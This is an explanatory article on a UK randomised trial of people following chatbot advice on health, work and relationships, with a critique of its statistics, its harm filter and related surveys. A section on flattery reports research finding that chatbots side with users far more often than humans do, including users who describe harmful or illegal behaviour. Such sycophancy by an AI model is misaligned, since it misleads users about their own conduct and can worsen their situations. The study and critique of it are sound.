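# The UK trial in which people followed AI life advice but were no happier

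## What was reported in September 2026 and how the trial was run

Many people now bring worries about health, work and relationships to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, wanted to know whether people act on the advice they get and whether they feel better for it. With colleagues at Limbic AI, a medical AI company, they ran a randomised trial on adults in the UK and posted the first results in November 2025.

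The following year, on 1 September 2026, 山下 (2026), a columnist for the Japanese news site ITmedia, reported in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動* that about 80% of people who took personal problems to an AI followed its advice but were no happier. This summary is roughly accurate but easy to misread.

The 80% figure rounds up a range. Two to three weeks after the conversation, between 74.6% and 79.3% of the advice group (participants assigned to discuss a personal problem) reported acting on the chatbot's advice, with the share varying slightly depending on the instructions the researchers had given the chatbot. In the hobby group, whose members talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest, 55.4% reported acting on its advice, such as a suggestion of a game to try. Discussing a personal problem rather than a hobby therefore raised the share by 19 to 24 percentage points.

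"No happier" means no happier than the hobby group. As 山下 explains further down the column, both groups had returned to roughly their starting level of well-being by the follow-up session, two to three weeks after the first. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot about something, so there was no comparison group that didn't use one.

The headline also calls the research a 調査, which can mean a survey or any other kind of investigation. The study was a randomized trial. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either a problem or a hobby, then compared the two groups, which makes the result considerably stronger than a survey's would be.

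### Two versions of the same preprint

The researchers have published the trial as a preprint. The 2025 version, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues' *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, described 2,302 participants, all of whom talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The 2026 version nearly triples the sample and adds two models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It is the fourth version of the preprint, dated 26 August 2026, according to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ. At that date it had not yet been peer reviewed.

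| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | August 2026 |
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Advice group who reported following advice | 75.6% overall | 74.6% to 79.3%, depending on the condition |
| Hobby group who reported following advice | 59.5% | 55.4% |

Luettgau and colleagues had listed the first version's reliance on a single model as a limit on how far their findings generalise, and the extra models address this. GPT-4o was also already more than a year old when they recruited. ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports that the larger sample showed no lasting benefit from any of the three models. Differences between models deserve more caution than differences between the advice and hobby groups, because everyone in the 2025 version talked to GPT-4o rather than being randomly assigned a model.

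Limbic AI contributed mostly to the study's design. Four of the 2025 version's ten authors designed the study. One of them, Max Rollwage, was at Limbic AI, and another, Keno Juechems, did most of the work there before the paper came out. Institute staff collected the data and ran the statistics.

### How many people in the UK ask AI for advice

The trial matters partly because many people in the UK use AI for life advice outside a laboratory, though survey figures depend on the exact question.

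Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a commercial survey published in August, reported that 43% of UK adults have asked a chatbot for personal advice, most often about health, money and careers. It also reported that 18% of adults had acted on such advice without a second opinion, rising to two in five among Generation Z, the youngest adults.

The AI Security Institute asked more than 2,000 UK adults whether they use AI for emotional support or social interaction. One in three did, and one in 25 did so every day, according to Techworld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025). The institute published these results in a report that also covers two years of tests on more than 30 advanced AI systems.

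Trust in AI also appears to be high. Enock and Margetts surveyed UK users for the Oxford Internet Institute at the University of Oxford and reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* that people look to AI for personal guidance on a range of topics. According to the institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, 67% of respondents said they trusted the models for information about health. Women were more likely than men to use the models for personal and emotional support, while men used them more for practical tasks.

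None of these surveys can show whether the advice helps people. Uswitch asked about harm, and nearly a quarter of AI users said that wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem. But people who ask a chatbot about their marriage probably differ from people who don't, both in the state of their marriages and in other ways, and a survey can't separate the effect of the advice from the circumstances that led someone to ask for it.

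### Recruitment and the first questionnaires

The dates, pay, exclusions and retention figures below come from the 2025 version of the paper, in which Luettgau and colleagues describe the procedure step by step.

Between 3 and 10 July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,309 people in batches of 80 to 500 through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Participants had to live in the UK, be at least 18, speak fluent English and give written consent. The researchers paid them at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 an hour for the follow-up, to encourage them to return.

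The sample broadly matched the UK census on demographic characteristics, so the authors can fairly call it representative in that respect. But matching on age or sex does not correct for the fact that people who do online studies for money are at ease with computers and used to following instructions on a screen. The researchers also did not look for people in difficulty. They asked members of the general public to pick something to talk about, and a few may have had to search for a problem.

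Each participant first completed a long set of questionnaires about symptoms of depression and anxiety, physical complaints, sleep, mood, social life, feelings about work and general satisfaction with life. The researchers later derived a single well-being score from these answers. Participants also gave their demographic details and described how much they already used chatbots.

Participants then chose health, careers or relationships as their topic. Each topic came with 16 questions to help them settle on a specific issue. The health questions covered poor sleep, unexplained pain and drinking more than one would like, among other things. Those on relationships included loneliness, grief and having hurt others in ways one might regret, and those on careers included bullying, stalled progression and debt. The issue a person chose could be as mild as wanting more exercise or as serious as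 a bereavement.

The researchers assigned participants to their conditions only after this choice, because knowing that they would be discussing a problem might have influenced which topic people picked. In the sequence that Luettgau and colleagues describe, the hobby group had also been through one of these lists, so they too had spent a few minutes thinking about what was wrong with their health, job or relationships before discussing their hobby.

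### Nine sets of instructions

Each participant had an equal chance of being assigned to any of nine conditions. Eight made up the advice group and the ninth was the hobby group. The conditions differed in their system prompt, the text that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts and that the user never sees.

In all eight advice conditions, the researchers instructed the chatbot to talk with the user about a personal issue, or an area of life the user wanted to improve, and to help the user work through it. They also varied three factors with two settings each, which produced the eight conditions. This is called a 2×2×2 factorial design.

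| Factor | Instructions at one setting | Instructions at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Minimal: act as a helpful assistant with expertise in therapy and medicine, and keep the user safe | Safety-oriented: give only evidence-based advice, check whether it could be unsuitable for this user, reach decisions jointly, refer to experts or helplines where needed |
| Actionable advice | General: talk to the user as a good friend would and give any advice that could help | Actionable: talk to the user as a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician would, and give specific steps such as an activity, a habit or a person to contact |
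| Personalisation | No additional information about the user | Information about the user, such as demographics and questionnaire answers |

A factorial design lets the researchers test all three factors on the same 2,046 people instead of running a separate experiment for each. To measure the effect of personalisation, they compare everyone in the four personalised conditions with everyone in the other four, roughly 1,023 people on each side. The other two factors, safety and actionable advice, are evenly mixed on both sides, so they cancel out. The researchers then regroup the same people to test each of those factors. The design also lets them check for interactions, where one instruction works differently in the presence of another. For example, a chatbot with a long list of safety rules might respond less to a request for concrete steps.

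The actionable setting gives the chatbot a definition of good actionable advice, but it also changes the chatbot's role from friend to professional. If people had followed one kind of advice more than the other, it would have been hard to tell whether the concreteness or the professional manner was responsible. The safety prompts have a similar problem. The long one adds more than a dozen rules but also drops the short one's line casting the chatbot as an expert in therapy and medicine.

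The personalised and non-personalised chatbots also differed less than it sounds. In every condition, including the hobby group, the prompt contained the participant's topic, one question and the participant's answer to it. Even a chatbot without personalisation was therefore told, say, that the participant often had difficulty sleeping. The personalised one was given more information about the participant. Neither had anything like the months of past conversations that a consumer chatbot with a memory may hold, as Luettgau and colleagues note.

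The hobby prompt was much simpler. It gave the topic, the question and the answer, followed by little more than an instruction to engage with the user on that topic for the next 20 minutes. It included no role for the chatbot and no aim of helping anyone, and the chatbot was to give advice only if it came up.

### The conversation and the follow-up

Participants then talked with the chatbot for 20 minutes. The researchers had told them that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution, and had asked them to keep to their topic. At the end of each session, the researchers told everyone where to find mental health support. A filter screened the chatbot's replies for harmful advice before participants saw them. Ordinary users of GPT-4o do not have this filter. The institute kept the conversations and answers on its own secure storage, and participants knew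 this before they agreed to take part, which may have made some of them franker.

To check that people had stuck to their topics, the researchers used GPT-4o itself as an autograder, a language model that classifies or scores text according to written criteria. It was given each conversation with a numbered list of five categories (hobbies, mental health, physical health, relationships and careers) and instructed to return only the number of the main subject. By this measure, 98.5% of conversations matched the assigned type of topic, either a problem or a hobby.

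The researchers also used autograders to estimate how serious each problem was, how drastic the advice was and how much the chatbot flattered the user, because there were more than two thousand conversations, too many to reread by hand for each question. How far to trust autograders depends on the task. Sorting hobbies from health problems is easy. When the researchers had a model summarise the central problem of each conversation in a few words, they checked 200 of the summaries against the originals by hand and agreed with 95.5% of them. It is much harder to judge whether a reply is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness, and in this case GPT-4o was grading conversations it had helped to write.

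Immediately after the conversation, participants filled in the mood and well-being questionnaires again. They also rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice seemed and how valuable it was to themselves and to others, and said whether they intended to follow it. The two rounds of questionnaires were about half an hour apart, so they could detect a change in mood but were unlikely to detect a change in anyone's life.

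The researchers invited everyone back in batches between 17 and 31 July 2025, two to three weeks after the first session, and gave each batch up to seven days to respond. Participants answered the well-being questionnaires a third time and reported whether they had followed the advice. The researchers also asked everyone, including those who had not followed the advice, whether it had made them feel better. The trial measured advice-following only through participants' own reports, and nobody observed what they did in those weeks.

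Of the 2,309 people recruited, 2,197 completed both sessions, a retention rate of about 95%. That is very good for an online study with a gap of weeks, and the higher pay for the second session presumably helped. Retention matters because people do not drop out at random. If those who felt worse after discussing a problem had not returned, the advice group would have looked healthier at follow-up than it was. Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between conditions, either between the sessions or during the conversation, when 17 people left. So few people were missing that even uneven dropout could not have changed the averages much.

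The researchers excluded seven people for apparently using another AI to write their side of the conversation. An autograder flagged anyone with more than two messages that looked machine-written, and a human then checked each case. This left 2,302 participants for the analysis, 2,190 of them with both sessions.

### What random assignment allows, and what it does not

The researchers assigned people to discuss either their problems or their hobbies with a chatbot. If they had instead compared people who chose these topics themselves, the group discussing problems would probably have been unhappier from the start. Statisticians can try to adjust for such differences, but only for those they have thought of and measured.

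Random assignment also balances differences between people that nobody has thought of. When chance alone decides who goes into which group, the groups will be alike on average in loneliness, optimism, trust in computers and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If the groups then differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference. This is the basis for saying that a conversation about a personal problem leads more people to report acting on a chatbot's advice than a conversation about a hobby does.

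This applies only to what the researchers assigned, which was the subject of the conversation and the three settings of the prompt. They could not assign people to follow the advice or to have a serious problem. Participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice, so comparing those who did with those who didn't has the same weakness as a survey. Someone already determined to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better a few weeks later, regardless of how good the advice was. Luettgau and colleagues repeat this warning several times in the 2025 version. Many of the trial's more striking findings come from comparing groups that the researchers did not assign.

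Earlier studies had found that people's mood lifts for a while after talking to an AI, but nobody could tell whether the lift came from dealing with a problem or from having a pleasant exchange with something that writes like an attentive person. Luettgau and colleagues therefore had the control group talk to the AI about hobbies. Both groups would have a pleasant conversation, so any difference between them would come from discussing a problem and getting advice on it.

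The trial had no control group that went without a conversation, so it cannot show whether 20 minutes with a chatbot affects well-being. It also had no group that took the same problem to a friend or counsellor, so it cannot show whether AI advice is a decent substitute. If both groups end with the same well-being, that is equally consistent with neither conversation doing any lasting good and with both doing a little.

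The hobby group is also an imperfect comparison. Its chatbot had no therapeutic role and gave less advice, so the two groups differed in the chatbot's manner as well as the subject. This hardly matters for judging whether people are better off taking their problems to a chatbot than chatting with it about something they enjoy. It matters more for working out whether the subject or the chatbot's manner caused any difference.

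### How to read the trial's numbers

Most results from the trial come with a 95% interval. In the 2025 version, for example, advice-following was 75.6% in the advice group and 59.5% in the hobby group, a gap of 16 percentage points with a 95% interval from 10 to 22.

The researchers calculate such an interval with a Bayesian model, which starts from a rough range of possibilities and narrows it with the data. Each condition has an unknown probability *p* that a participant will report following the advice. The model uses the log-odds of *p*, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), because log-odds can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Before any data come in, the log-odds follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This amounts to assuming that the true rate is probably between 12% and 88%, which is vague enough for the answers of a few hundred people to outweigh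 it.

A computer then generates 8,000 sets of rates, and the sets that best fit both the data and the starting assumption appear most often. Each set gives one value for the gap between the advice group and the hobby group. Most of these values cluster around 16 points. The 95% interval (a "highest posterior density interval" in the paper) is the narrowest range that contains 95% of them, or 7,600 values.

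Given the data and the model, there is a 95% probability that the true gap lies between 10 and 22 points. This range describes uncertainty about an average. It does not mean that 95% of people became 10 to 22% more inclined to follow advice. It also does not account for possible inaccuracy in the answers. If a third of the participants had said yes only to be polite, the interval would be just as narrow.

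Luettgau and colleagues count an effect as real when its interval excludes zero, as this one comfortably does. When an interval includes zero, its width matters. For instance, they checked whether people who followed the advice had received longer messages from the chatbot. The messages were on average half a word shorter, with an interval from 2.4 words shorter to 1.4 words longer. That interval includes zero but is very narrow for replies that ran to many words, so one can conclude that any overall difference in length was trivial. An interval from 80 words shorter to 80 words longer would also have included zero, but we would have learned almost nothing from it. The claim that people were no happier rests on an interval that includes zero, so the strength of the claim depends on that interval's width.

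The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, arguing that Bayesian estimates from a single model are less prone to false alarms. That seems a bit optimistic, because the model's starting assumptions treat each condition separately and so do little to pull stray results towards the rest. Across dozens of comparisons, a few intervals are likely to exclude zero by chance. A result whose interval barely excludes zero deserves less confidence than the one whose interval runs from 10 to 22.

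Luettgau and colleagues based their number of participants on the sample sizes of similar studies, not on a formal power calculation. Researchers usually make this calculation before recruiting. They decide on the smallest effect they would care about and work out how many people they need for a good chance of detecting it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, did this for a Google DeepMind trial in which people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They chose an effect of 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another), ran 5,000 simulated experiments, and concluded that 380 people per condition would give them at least a 90% chance of finding it. They aimed for 1,140 participants and ended up with 992.

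A missing power calculation doesn't weaken a clear effect. It matters more when a study finds nothing, because readers need to know whether the study could have detected an effect. The weak point here is the hobby group, which, with nine conditions of equal size, had only about 256 members, against 2,046 in the advice group. Roughly nine-tenths of the uncertainty in the 16-point gap comes from the hobby group.

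By the standard formula, groups of these sizes give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. Splitting the same people evenly between advice and hobbies would have lowered that to below 0.14, but made comparisons between the prompts less precise. The trial could detect smaller differences in well-being than this rough figure suggests, because the researchers compared each participant with their own starting score, and people's scores barely moved relative to one another between sessions. The 2026 version can detect even smaller differences. If the researchers kept the equal nine-way split, its hobby group has about 720 people, which lowers the detectable difference to about 0.13 standard deviations even without accounting for starting scores.

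## What advice the chatbots gave and how harmful replies were filtered out

Participants had chosen health, careers or relationships as their topic, but these labels are broad. Health, for example, includes both giving up vaping and living with unexplained pain. To find out what people had discussed, Luettgau and colleagues used a language model that had written short summaries of participants' problems. They gave it 200 of these summaries and asked it to suggest about ten themes. They then revised their instructions to reduce the overlap between themes and had the model sort the remaining conversations. These figures, like those on the amount of advice, come from the 2025 version.

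Five of the resulting ten topics are about health: physical illness, fitness and lifestyle, mental health conditions, everyday stress and anxiety, and sleep. The other five are work, relationships, money and housing, life changes and personal development, and hobbies. People in the advice group most often talked about physical illness, work and relationships. A dispute with a manager counted as a work problem, so "relationships" covers only private life. The researchers checked 200 of the model's assignments by hand and agreed with 97.5% of them.

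The summaries used only what participants wrote, so the topics describe people's problems, not the advice they got. Luettgau and colleagues believe the advice was mostly non-technical, even on health, because they recruited members of the public rather than patients. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o gets medical or legal facts right.

### How much advice people received

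The researchers measured advice density, the share of the chatbot's messages that contained advice. An autograder labelled each message as advice or not. Any recommendation, suggestion or instruction counted as advice, including a list of board games the user might enjoy, but questions, greetings, sympathy and plain information did not.

By this broad definition, even the hobby group received about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, although its chatbot had not been instructed to give any. The figure for the advice group was 0.52 higher (95% interval 0.48 to 0.55). If both numbers are on the same scale from 0 to 1, as they appear to be, about nine in ten of the chatbot's messages to the advice group contained advice. The trial therefore compared frequent advice about a problem with a moderate amount of advice about hobbies.

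Density varied only slightly between prompts. The long safety prompt lowered it by about 4 percentage points, perhaps because it told the chatbot to ask follow-up questions and check that it had understood, and such messages often contain no advice. The request for actionable advice raised density by about 2 points on average. It added 4 or 5 points when combined with the short safety prompt and nothing when combined with the long one, though the interval for this interaction only just excludes zero. Personalisation had no detectable effect on density.

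Density counts a message with one suggestion the same as a message with six, so it misses much of the actionable prompt's effect. That prompt made the average message about 42 words longer, while the safety prompt added 7 words and personalisation added 2. People in the advice group, who were asked to discuss a problem, got advice more often than those in the hobby group, and probably more of it each time, since messages in the advice group were about 100 words longer.

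### How the researchers built the harm filter

Because participants were discussing real problems, the researchers wanted to catch bad advice before anyone saw it. Human reviewers could not read every reply during a live conversation, so the researchers trained a language model to do it.

The researchers worked with Pareto AI, a company that supplies expert-labelled training data, to recruit nine advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches. The advisers wrote a grading rubric for each of four areas: medicine, mental health, relationships and careers. The rubrics ran from 0 for safe advice to 4 for severely harmful advice, depending on how far the advice departed from best practice and how much psychological or physical harm it could do. A list of forbidden phrases would not have worked because, as Pareto's *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety* points out, telling someone to stop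 taking a medication could save their life, endanger it or make no difference, depending on the drug and the patient.

To cover every level of harm, the researchers then had GPT-4 write 6,707 examples, each with a user's message and a reply. Two professionals graded each example independently, and a third stepped in if their grades differed by more than one point. The researchers dropped examples on which the graders still disagreed widely, leaving 6,274.

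The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, by continuing its training on the graded examples until it could predict the grades itself. On the full five-level scale it matched the experts' grade 70% of the time, and most of its mistakes were off by only a little. The trial's filter only had to decide whether to let a reply through, so the researchers trained a version to sort replies into safe (levels 0 and 1) or harmful (levels 3 and 4). It was right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the same model before fine-tuning and 93% for GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. A version with nearly nine times as many parameters reached only 97%, so the researchers chose the smaller model, which was cheaper to run.

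During the trial, the system discarded any reply that the filter flagged as harmful and had the chatbot write another, so participants saw only the replacement.

### What the 96% accuracy figure means

The filter learned from the experts' grades, and the experts often disagreed. Luettgau and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

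κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two graders agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Area | Examples written | Agreement between experts (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1,236 | 0.35 |
| Careers | 2,257 | 0.25 |
| Relationships | 1,661 | 0.23 |
| Mental health | 1,553 | 0.11 |

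The researchers describe these low values as slight to fair. If two graders each use all five levels equally often, they match 20% of the time by luck. A kappa of 0.35 then means that they give the same grade 48% of the time, and a kappa of 0.11 means 29%. The standard form of kappa somewhat understates agreement here, because it counts a 3 against a 4 as the same size of disagreement as a 0 against a 4. Two experts can disagree about the exact level and still agree that the advice is harmful.

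Because the experts disagreed, the researchers ignored the grades of those whose kappa fell below 0.21 and removed the most disputed examples. This is a reasonable way to get cleaner training data, but it also makes the test easier, because the disputed examples are probably the hard ones. The test for the safe-or-harmful version also left out every example at level 2, the borderline. The 96% accuracy is therefore for telling clearly acceptable advice from clearly harmful advice, in examples that a language model had written for the purpose. The filter also had to handle borderline replies during the trial, and the test didn't measure how well it could do that. This is particularly worrying for mental health, where mistakes could be serious and the experts agreed least about what counts as one.

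The test also contained a far higher share of harmful advice than real conversations do, since half of its 440 examples were harmful. If only one reply in a thousand were harmful and the filter got 4% of both kinds wrong, then out of 10,000 replies it would catch nearly all of the 10 harmful ones but also flag about 400 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms was probably lower, because most everyday replies are blander than the test examples. A false alarm also did little damage, since the participant just got a different reply. But because of false alarms, the number of flags isn't a reliable count of harmful replies. The researchers checked the flagged replies by hand after the trial.

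### How often the chatbots produced harmful advice

After this review, the researchers classed 0.09% of replies as potentially harmful in the 2025 version. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one such reply. No participant reported seeing harmful or distressing content.

This count excludes any harmful replies the filter missed, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. Pareto states that no harmful messages reached participants, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The filter made mistakes on a test of clear-cut cases, so it probably made some in live conversations too.

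ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports that, in the 2026 version, 0.33% of replies were potentially harmful and 73 of the 6,474 participants (1.13%) would have seen one without the filter.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful replies | 0.09% | 0.33% |
| People who would have seen at least one | 22 (0.96%) | 73 (1.13%) |

The share of replies that were harmful nearly quadrupled, while the share of people who received one hardly rose. If conversations were about as long in both versions, each affected person would have received roughly three times as many harmful replies as before. One of the added models may have tended to keep giving bad advice once it had started. The two versions may also have counted harmful replies differently. The Japanese summary attributes the 0.33% to the automatic filter and does not mention a manual review, which would have removed false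 alarms. Until that is clear, the increase is weak evidence that the added models give worse advice than GPT-4o.

Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that the long safety prompt reduced harmful replies, but with only 22 people affected across all nine conditions, the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect. Pareto concludes from this result that nobody can make a chatbot safe through instructions alone, which may be true, but the trial had too few cases to show it. Pareto's summary also makes the result look firmer than it is by reporting 22 affected people under the short safety prompt and about 22 under the long one, when 22 is the total for the whole trial. The small number of cases also limits the finding that harmful replies were no more common when the problem was serious or the advice drastic.

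### Why low harm in the trial does not make ordinary chatbots safe

The trial's participants talked to a filtered chatbot, so their well-being and symptoms can't be used to judge how an unfiltered one would affect people. The 0.09% figure is more useful here because it is an estimate of what GPT-4o wrote before filtering.

Even that estimate depends on the filter. Replacing a bad reply also changed the rest of the conversation. In an ordinary chatbot, the bad reply stays on the screen, the user responds to it, and the chatbot may build on it. The filter was also trained on exchanges of one message and one reply, so it was well suited to catching a dangerous instruction but less suited to detecting that a chatbot had gradually encouraged someone's mistaken belief about their partner over 20 minutes.

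The conversations were also short and mostly about low-stakes problems. Luettgau and colleagues note that the cases causing the most public alarm involve people in distress and conversations over long periods, and they warn against treating their findings as proof that AI advice is safe in general.

A rate of about 1% of people per conversation is not negligible for products with hundreds of millions of users. If a million people each had one unfiltered conversation like those in the trial, about 9,600 would see at least one potentially harmful reply. Most would probably ignore it or come to no harm, but some would be hurt by following it.

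### Flattery, and advice that experts prefer

Some poor advice isn't dangerous enough for a harm filter to catch. If someone describes a row with their sister and the chatbot wrongly tells them they behaved perfectly well, the reply could make the row worse, but no professional would grade it as severely harmful.

Myra Cheng, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford, and colleagues studied this kind of failure in a paper published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 AI models requests for personal advice from existing collections, and posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. According to Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026), the models endorsed the user's behaviour 49% more often than humans did. This is a relative difference, so if humans had sided with the user in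 40 cases out of 100, the models would have done so in about 60.

HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that the models also tended to go along with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour. Cheng said that, by default, their advice does not "tell people that they're wrong". The 11 models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, two of the three in the UK trial, so the finding is relevant to the advice that participants received. Akbulut and colleagues cite follow-up experiments that found sycophantic advice can change how people feel about their relationships.

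People who answer strangers on a forum devoted to assigning blame may be blunter than a friend would be, so some of the 49% could come from comparing the chatbots with unusually harsh humans. That wouldn't excuse the chatbots' endorsement of illegal behaviour.

Other evidence is more favorable to AI. *When AI Gives Advice* (December 2025) compared AI-written advice with people's replies to requests for help on Reddit. In two studies with 210 participants in total, experts who did not know who had written each reply ranked the AI's advice higher. The project also had a language model lightly edit human comments in response to reviewers' notes, for instance by softening the tone or adding one concrete step, while keeping each comment within 15% of its original length.

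These results are compatible with Cheng's. A reply can be clear, warm and well organised and still side with the user too readily, and a rater who sees only one side of a dispute is unlikely to notice. Readers in the Reddit comparison also judged how good the advice looked without having to follow it and see the results.

### When good information does not reach the user

In a University of Oxford trial, researchers studied what happens when people use a chatbot to decide what to do about a medical problem. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios describing symptoms and asked them to identify possible conditions and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models, including GPT-4o, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

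The models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. The University of Oxford attributes the gap to a two-way breakdown in communication. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, which people struggled to tell apart.

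Any filter that judges replies one at a time can miss advice that is wrong because the user left something out. If a user with a headache forgets to mention a stiff neck, the reply may suit the symptoms they described but be wrong for their actual condition. The Oxford participants were working from a script, and people with real symptoms might describe them better, or might be too worried to do so. Either way, a model's knowledge is a poor predictor of how well its users will do.

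Accuracy is also a problem on technical questions. The UK consumer organisation Which? asked each of six AI tools 40 questions on subjects including money, law, health and travel, and found inaccurate, unclear and risky advice that could prove costly if followed. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes research with a more favourable result on personal finance. The models gave sensible general guidance, such as saving more and taking less risk with age, but often failed to adjust properly when someone lost their job. Their advice also varied with the user's gender and financial literacy. Such generic advice would easily pass a harm filter, but it may fail people when their circumstances change.

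### How many people say wrong advice has hurt them

In Opinium's poll for Uswitch, 23% of AI users reported harm, much more than the trial's figures would suggest. Uswitch estimates that this amounts to more than five million people. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) lists the kinds of problem: embarrassment (30%), financial losses (25%), health scares (24%) and damaged relationships (21%).

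Uswitch, a comparison and switching service, commissioned the poll and publicised the result. The answers are people's own accounts, and nobody checked whether the advice was wrong or whether it caused the problem. Embarrassment, the most common complaint, is much milder than the word "harmed" in the headline suggests. In the same poll, more users said they had become more open with friends and family since turning to AI (21%) than said they had become less open (16%).

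The poll's 23% and the trial's 1% are closer than they look, because the poll covered everything that had ever gone wrong, on any subject and with any chatbot, while the trial covered one filtered conversation. If each conversation independently carried the 0.96% risk from the 2025 version, a person would need about 27 conversations to have a 23% chance of seeing at least one potentially harmful reply. A regular user could reach that number in a month. This doesn't confirm the poll, since people can see a harmful reply without being hurt by it, but many people can have a bad experience even when the risk per conversation is low.

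## How many people followed the advice, and what that figure measures

The researchers recorded each participant's answer about following the advice as yes or no. In the 2025 version, 75.6% of the advice group said yes, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues call this a 27% increase, which is the 16-percentage-point gap divided by the hobby group's rate. The gap is wider in the 2026 version, mostly because the hobby group's rate fell.

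| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the advice and hobby groups | 16 points | 19 to 24 points |
| Advice group's rate relative to the hobby group's | 27% higher | 35% to 43% higher |
| Hobby group's rate as a share of the advice group's | 79% | 70% to 74% |

In the 2026 version, 55% of people who discussed a hobby with a chatbot reported following its advice, which is over two-thirds of the headline rate of 80%.

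A chatbot evidently doesn't need to discuss people's problems for more than half of them to say they took its advice. But the hobby group's 55% doesn't show how many people would have acted on whatever advice they got about their health or career, because the hobby group's advice was different and much of it was probably easier and more pleasant to follow.

### Differences between the models

The share of people who followed the advice ranged from 74.6% to 79.3% across the eight sets of instructions, not the three models. That is about as much variation as chance alone would produce. With roughly 720 people in each condition, the highest and lowest of eight groups with the same true rate would typically differ by 4 or 5 points. One instruction, such as personalisation, could still have a small effect that is hard to distinguish from this chance variation.

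The 2025 version puts the rate of following advice at 75.6% for GPT-4o. If the 2026 version kept those 2,302 people and added about 4,170 who talked to Llama or Gemini, the average rate for the two added models must be between about 74% and 81%. That would rule out a large difference between GPT-4o and the average of the other two, but it wouldn't give separate rates for Llama and Gemini.

In the hobby group, the same calculation gives about 53% for the added models, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o hobby group had only about 250 people, so a six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

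### Who was counted, and a puzzle in the rates by topic

The 2025 rates leave out the roughly 5% of people who did not return for the second session, but this dropout matters little for the overall figure. The advice group's rate would fall to about 72% if none of the missing people had followed the advice and rise to about 77% if all of them had.

The rates by topic are harder to reconcile with the overall rates. For the 2026 version, ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports that 70.9% of people followed advice about health, 64.5% about relationships and 61.4% about careers. All three are below 74.6%, the lowest rate in any advice condition. This would be impossible if both sets of figures described the same people in the same way, because an average can't be higher than every number it combines. The 2025 version has the same problem, with topic rates of 73.0%, 70.5% and 64.8% and an overall rate of 75.6%.

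One possible reason is that some people discussed another topic, such as a hobby, and followed advice more often. In the 2025 version, the comparison by topic covers 1,698 of the roughly 1,950 people in the advice group who came back. But even if all of the other 250 or so had said they followed the advice, the overall rate would have reached only 73% or 74%.

Including members of the hobby group in the topic rates wouldn't explain the difference either. An autograder might file a hobby such as running under health, but adding the entire hobby group would lower the overall rate only to about 74%. Counting everyone who dropped out as not having followed the advice would bring the 2025 figures much closer together, but would leave most of the difference in the 2026 version.

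The overall rate might also leave out people who said they had received no advice, which the researchers asked about straight after the conversation. This would explain the difference between the overall and topic rates if the topic rates include these people and if they made up about 8% of the advice group in the 2025 version and 15% in the 2026 version. Those percentages seem high given that about nine in ten of the chatbot's messages in these conversations contained advice, so the difference remains unexplained.

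Until someone explains why the topic rates differ from the overall rate, they are useful mainly for comparing topics. In the 2025 version, people followed health advice clearly more often than career advice. Relationship advice fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. If the topic rates have the more complete denominator, the share of people who followed advice about a personal problem is closer to two-thirds than to four-fifths.

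### What a "yes" can mean

Participants who said they had followed the advice may have done much less than Yamashita's headline suggests. In a 20-minute conversation, a chatbot might recommend a regular bedtime, less coffee, a breathing exercise and a visit to the doctor. Someone who only cut down on coffee could truthfully say they had followed its advice.

This also complicates the comparison between the groups. Suppose that people follow any one suggestion with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that they follow at least one of *k* suggestions is then

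1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

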